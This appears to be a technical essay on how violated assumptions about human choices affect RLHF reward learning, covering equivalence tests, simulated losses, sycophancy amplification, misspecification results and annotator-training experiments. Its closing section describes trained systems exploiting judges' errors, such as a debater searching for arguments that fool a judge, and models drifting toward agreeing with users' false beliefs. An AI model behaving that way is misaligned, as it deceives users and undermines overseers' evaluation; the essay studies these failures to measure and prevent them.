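A researcher can test the explanation more directly by randomly assigning half of each group to read a definition of harm with worked examples, while the other half sees only the word "harmful". If the 30-point gap nearly disappears among those who read the definition, most of it came from different interpretations of the word, and the developer should rewrite the instructions. If the gap remains and interviews confirm that people understood the definition, the groups probably disagree about the answers themselves.

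## Deciding what a failed assumption means for the algorithm

No simple formula describes people exactly, so almost any assumption about them will fail a significance test if the study collects enough choices from participants. A developer needs to know how much worse the trained system will be because the assumption is wrong. The test doesn't measure this, since a statistically significant violation can leave the system almost unchanged and one too small for the study to detect can make it much worse.

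### Showing that a violation is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that an assumption holds, because a small study can miss a large violation. An equivalence test can support the conclusion that any violation is too small to matter. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest violation that would not matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval around the estimated violation. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the data support calling the violation negligible. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction of violation, each with a 5% risk of error.

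| Estimated difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Negligible, with a 5-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 point | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Yes |
| 1 point | 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | No | Not shown |
| 9 points | 5 | 0.8 to 17.2 | No | Not shown |

A paper could report the last result as "no significant violation", although the best estimate is nearly twice the margin.

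Equivalence tests need large samples. If judges are right about 60% of the time in both conditions, a study needs about 1,640 judges per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is under 5 points. Detecting a real 5-point difference takes about 1,470.

### Carrying a result through to the reward

The margin should come from the algorithm, and a simulation can supply it:

1. Fit the choice rule that people followed in the experiment.
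2. Choose true values for a set of answers, and generate choices between them from the fitted rule.
3. Train a reward model on those choices under the rule that the algorithm assumes.
4. Optimise against the learned reward, and score the result by the true values.
5. Repeat with choices generated from the assumed rule. The difference between the two scores is the loss caused by the violation.

Suppose the quality and length of answers are independent and normally distributed. Suppose also that when two answers are equally good but one is a standard deviation longer, people choose the longer one 55% of the time. Then b is 0.2 in the earlier formula for length bias. With enough data, the reward model learns to score each answer as its quality plus 0.2 times its length. The developer uses these scores to pick the highest-scoring of 64 answers.

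| How often people choose the longer answer | Quality of the pick, in standard deviations above average | Loss of quality | Extra length, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.34 | none | 0 |
| 55% | 2.30 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 62% | 2.10 | 11% | 1.0 |
| 73% | 1.66 | 29% | 1.7 |

In a large study, the difference between a rate of 55% and the assumed 50% would be highly statistically significant, even though it lowers quality by only 2%. A developer who could accept a 5% loss could tolerate a rate of 58%, so the margin for the equivalence test would be 8 percentage points.

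The same 55% can be dangerous if the bias favours something harmful in itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses language models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. k is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker.

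Suppose annotators choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal correction 55% of the time, so the agreeing answer's learned reward is 0.2 higher. A model that starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time will do so 34% of the time after training with a reward weight of k = 1, 54% at k = 5 and 76% at k = 10. A study with 200 independent choices would probably not detect this bias, because a 55% result in a sample that size is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.16).

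Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. They also show that strong optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers have extremely high scores. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

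Simulated choices are only as accurate as the fitted rule that generates them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people using the change in expected return, because regret took too much computation for its tasks and Knox and colleagues had found that partial return matches human judgments poorly. According to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), researchers tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves. In that paper's own study, people often rated runs with similar rewards differently, but the simulated raters did not.

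The simulation should also copy which pairs the developer compares and how often. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when choices violate the Bradley-Terry formula, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time. If the developer compares C with A ten times as often as the other pairs, the reward model will rank C first and A last. If the developer compares A with B ten times as often instead, it will rank A first and B last, even though people's preferences are the same.

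*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a similar example for direct preference optimization, using three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Training raised the average reward when the data had ten comparisons of each pair. But training made the best answer the least likely of the three when the data had 50 comparisons between the two worse answers and five for each of the other pairs.

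### How sensitive reward learning is to a wrong model

Several researchers have studied this problem, mostly for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's actions instead of their comparisons. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a large distant one. An algorithm that assumes they considered both will infer that the distant reward is worth little to them.

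*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of people can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the researcher happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

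The encouraging result is a limit on the average squared error in the inferred reward:

error ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D measures how far people's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c depends on how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. Halving D halves the limit. The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

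Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing a moon-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' pooled data and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. As the assumed model of the human got closer to this program, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and a reward model for language can go wrong in far more ways.

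Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure error in a way that gives zero only when two rewards rank all possible behaviours identically. They object to using the distance between the two sets of reward numbers, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing which behaviour is best, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the numbers but makes the worst behaviour the best.

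By this measure, a wrong value for β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Even if a study showed with p < 0.001 that β is 0.8 instead of 1, the learned ranking would still be right. This holds only if β is the same for every person and every kind of item.

Other errors are much worse. The discount rate is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. This is because a reward can contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel out exactly at one discount rate, so they don't affect the behaviour of a person with that rate. If they are as large as 1,000 points and cancel at a rate of 0.90, up to 10 points per step will remain at 0.91, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. Small errors about how actions affect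 the world cause the same problem.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the error usually is. RLHF on single answers also avoids both problems, because it involves neither a sequence of moves nor discounting. But *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes another weakness that does affect it. Suppose people choose A over B 99% of the time and C over B 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts an even split between A and C. If the true figure for A over B is 99.9%, the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 91% of the time. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% takes over 1,000 choices for each pair, and a few lapses can hide the difference.

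An algorithm's performance can also suffer more from one wrong assumption than from the opposite one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work on whether people give feedback on the task or try to teach the learner. An algorithm that assumed people were teaching when they were only judging the task always did worse than one that made the opposite mistake. When developers are unsure how people behave, they can run the simulation for both mistakes and choose the assumption that reduces performance less if it is wrong.

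### Changing the model of people or the protocol

If a violation matters, a developer can change the model of people, change the protocol, or change how people answer.

Changing the model means replacing the formula with one that fits better, such as one based on regret instead of partial return, or one with a β that varies between comparisons, as in the method of Horter and colleagues. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest adding people's beliefs about what the AI system can do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, so the car will learn to take it and may drive off the edge if it still makes mistakes after training. Dandekar and colleagues found that simple priming changed participants' beliefs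 about an agent's abilities and significantly shifted their choices. In simulations, results were usually best when annotators had realistic beliefs about what the agent would be able to do after training.

A better description of people can make the algorithm harder to run. Learning with regret, for example, requires estimating the best possible behaviour again each time the reward changes. An alternative is an algorithm that can still work when its model of people is wrong. The method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the right result with enough data if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. The reference policy is roughly the record of how likely the original language model was to write each answer, which developers often have. Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward,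 just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This requires a way of identifying when an answer agrees with a false belief.

Changing the protocol means changing what people see or do. If annotators favour longer answers, the developer can show them pairs of equal length. Their choices will then contain no length bias, but the reward model will learn nothing about how to score differences in length. Researchers added cross-examination to debate because debaters exploited ambiguity. A developer could counter the rhetorical tricks in the detective-story debates by having another model rewrite both sides in the same plain style. The rewriting might remove details that the honest side needs, so the new protocol would need its own experiment.

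### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the remaining option, getting people to answer as the algorithm assumes. Their study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, used the delivery game from the work on regret. They tried three ways of moving people towards partial return or regret.

The first was to show participants either the partial return or the regret of each of the two drives they were comparing, without telling them to use it. This is impossible in real RLHF, because the developer doesn't know the true reward. The researchers included it to see whether people's choices could be influenced at all.

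The second was training, in which participants learned to calculate either partial return or the part of regret that differs between two drives from the same starting point. They practised on 12 pairs with feedback and then judged 50 new pairs. In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged pairs from a space game with different rewards.

The third was to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and for regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

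The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to move towards that rule.

| Method | People per condition | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the statistic | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
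| Train, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All three methods moved people towards partial return. People moved towards regret only when they were shown the statistic or trained in the same game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was tiring. Participants trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and thought they were worse at the calculation. People's preferences also matched regret fairly often without any help, so there was less room for improvement.

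In the tunnel game described earlier, neither rewording had a significant intended effect, but the wording meant to favour the change in expected return made choices fit the regret model significantly better.

Training people on partial return must have changed the rule they followed, because their choices fitted the regret model worse than the control group's did. If training had improved agreement only by teaching people the game's rewards, their choices should have fitted both the partial return and regret models better.

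### Better agreement did not always give a better reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained reward models on random portions of the data and counted how often the resulting driving was nearly optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 for random moves to 1 for the best possible driving. In the games without chance, the results were better than the control group's in seven of eight comparisons. In the games with random tunnels, they improved for the change in expected return and were mixed for regret.

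The exception was training people on partial return in the original game. Their choices agreed with the algorithm's assumption much more often, but the learned rewards were worse. Partial-return choices between drives of equal length can't show whether each move costs or earns money. Showing this takes pairs in which one drive ends early, and only 72 of the 500 pairs did. When the researchers added 50 artificial choices between such pairs, the learned rewards improved. Training probably also removed information about where each drive was heading, which the control group's more natural choices still contained.

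Training participants on regret in the new game and using the regret wording in the original game both improved the learned rewards, even though neither raised agreement with regret. These improvements may be due to chance, because the researchers judged them by looking at the curves, without a statistical test.

The choice of pairs may also partly explain why showing people partial return led to better rewards. The researchers collected the data for this experiment in two rounds, and the second contained only pairs in which one drive ended early. Partial return depends on such pairs, and they made up 46% of the data from people who saw partial return but only 21% of the control group's. A fair comparison would use the same mix in both groups.

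### What the tests can support

The significance tests compare individual choices, according to the paper's appendix on likelihoods. In most of the experiments, each condition had about 500 choices from only nine or ten people. If we assume an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 6, and the standard error of a difference in agreement is 7 or 8 points instead of 3. The shifts of 22 and 26 points towards partial return after training would still be significant, but the 7-point shift towards regret after training and the 10-point shift from rewording would not.

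The data allow a better test. Each person in one condition judged the same 50 pairs as a counterpart in each of the others, so the researchers could calculate one agreement rate per person and compare counterparts' rates. If all ten differences between two conditions went the same way, a signed-rank test would give p = 0.002. The researchers should also recheck the published tests of agreement. For the new game, the paper reports p = 0.049 for the difference between 60.0% and 86.3%, but Fisher's exact test on about 500 choices per group would give p far below 0.001.

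The exclusions in the training experiment are another concern. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. They based these exclusions on a survey after the task and on participants' choices in it, so the training may have affected who stayed. The regret group may have learned the game better, or it may include weaker participants like those removed from the other groups.

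### When trained answers are not truer answers

A developer could easily make people's choices fit a preference model perfectly by telling annotators always to choose the longer answer. A model that equates value with length would predict every choice, but the reward model would learn only the instruction and nothing about what people want.

The training experiment came close to this. After training, the researchers asked people which path had the highest "score so far" (for partial return) or the highest "biggest possible final score" (for regret), instead of which path they preferred. Participants were therefore doing a calculation, and the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of the new question. People trained on partial return also often followed a rule they didn't fully accept. Their agreement with it averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale from "always disagreed"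 to "always agreed", compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. This is a reasonable defence in the game, because the true reward is known and anyone can check whether the learned reward produces good driving. Training can also help when people accept a standard but apply it badly, as when annotators want factual accuracy but don't know how to check a source. No such check exists for tone or political balance, and a rule that annotators reject may replace their values with the developer's. Before using trained annotators, a developer could ask people who never learned the rule to compare a system built from trained annotators' answers with one built from untrained annotators' answers. If they don't prefer the first system, training has made the answers fit the algorithm's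 assumption better without improving the system.

### From the laboratory to training

The evidence on regret comes mostly from games in which participants were taught the rewards, so researchers can test in stages whether it carries over to people's own values. They could begin with a task where people have their own goals but can later say how well things went, such as planning a trip, and check whether regret still predicts their choices better than partial return. They should then recalculate the simulated loss with the new choice rule, because the size of a rule's errors can change even when the rule carries over.

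Unlike panel members, professional raters also know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their decisions when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A participant who believes the answers are only for research may therefore behave differently from an annotator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions also have an effect, which researchers could measure by repeating a sample of items at the start and end of real shifts, with the order randomised.

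The hardest step is generalising from results on fixed items to an AI system that searches for the judge's weaknesses. An experiment measures errors on answers the researcher chose, but training changes which answers the system produces. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training therefore also changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a reward predicts people's approval well in the training data, yet optimising it lowers their real approval.

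A low average error rate offers little protection against such a search. Suppose judges accept only 2% of the false arguments in an experiment. If a debater can try 100 arguments on a good imitation of the judge, and each has an independent 2% chance of working, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Researchers can measure this risk by paying people or training a model to find arguments that fool the judge, then testing those arguments on new judges. During training, they can also repeat the original experiment with the system's latest outputs. If judges become less accurate between rounds while the reward keeps rising, the system is probably learning to exploit their errors, and the developer should stop optimising against that reward.
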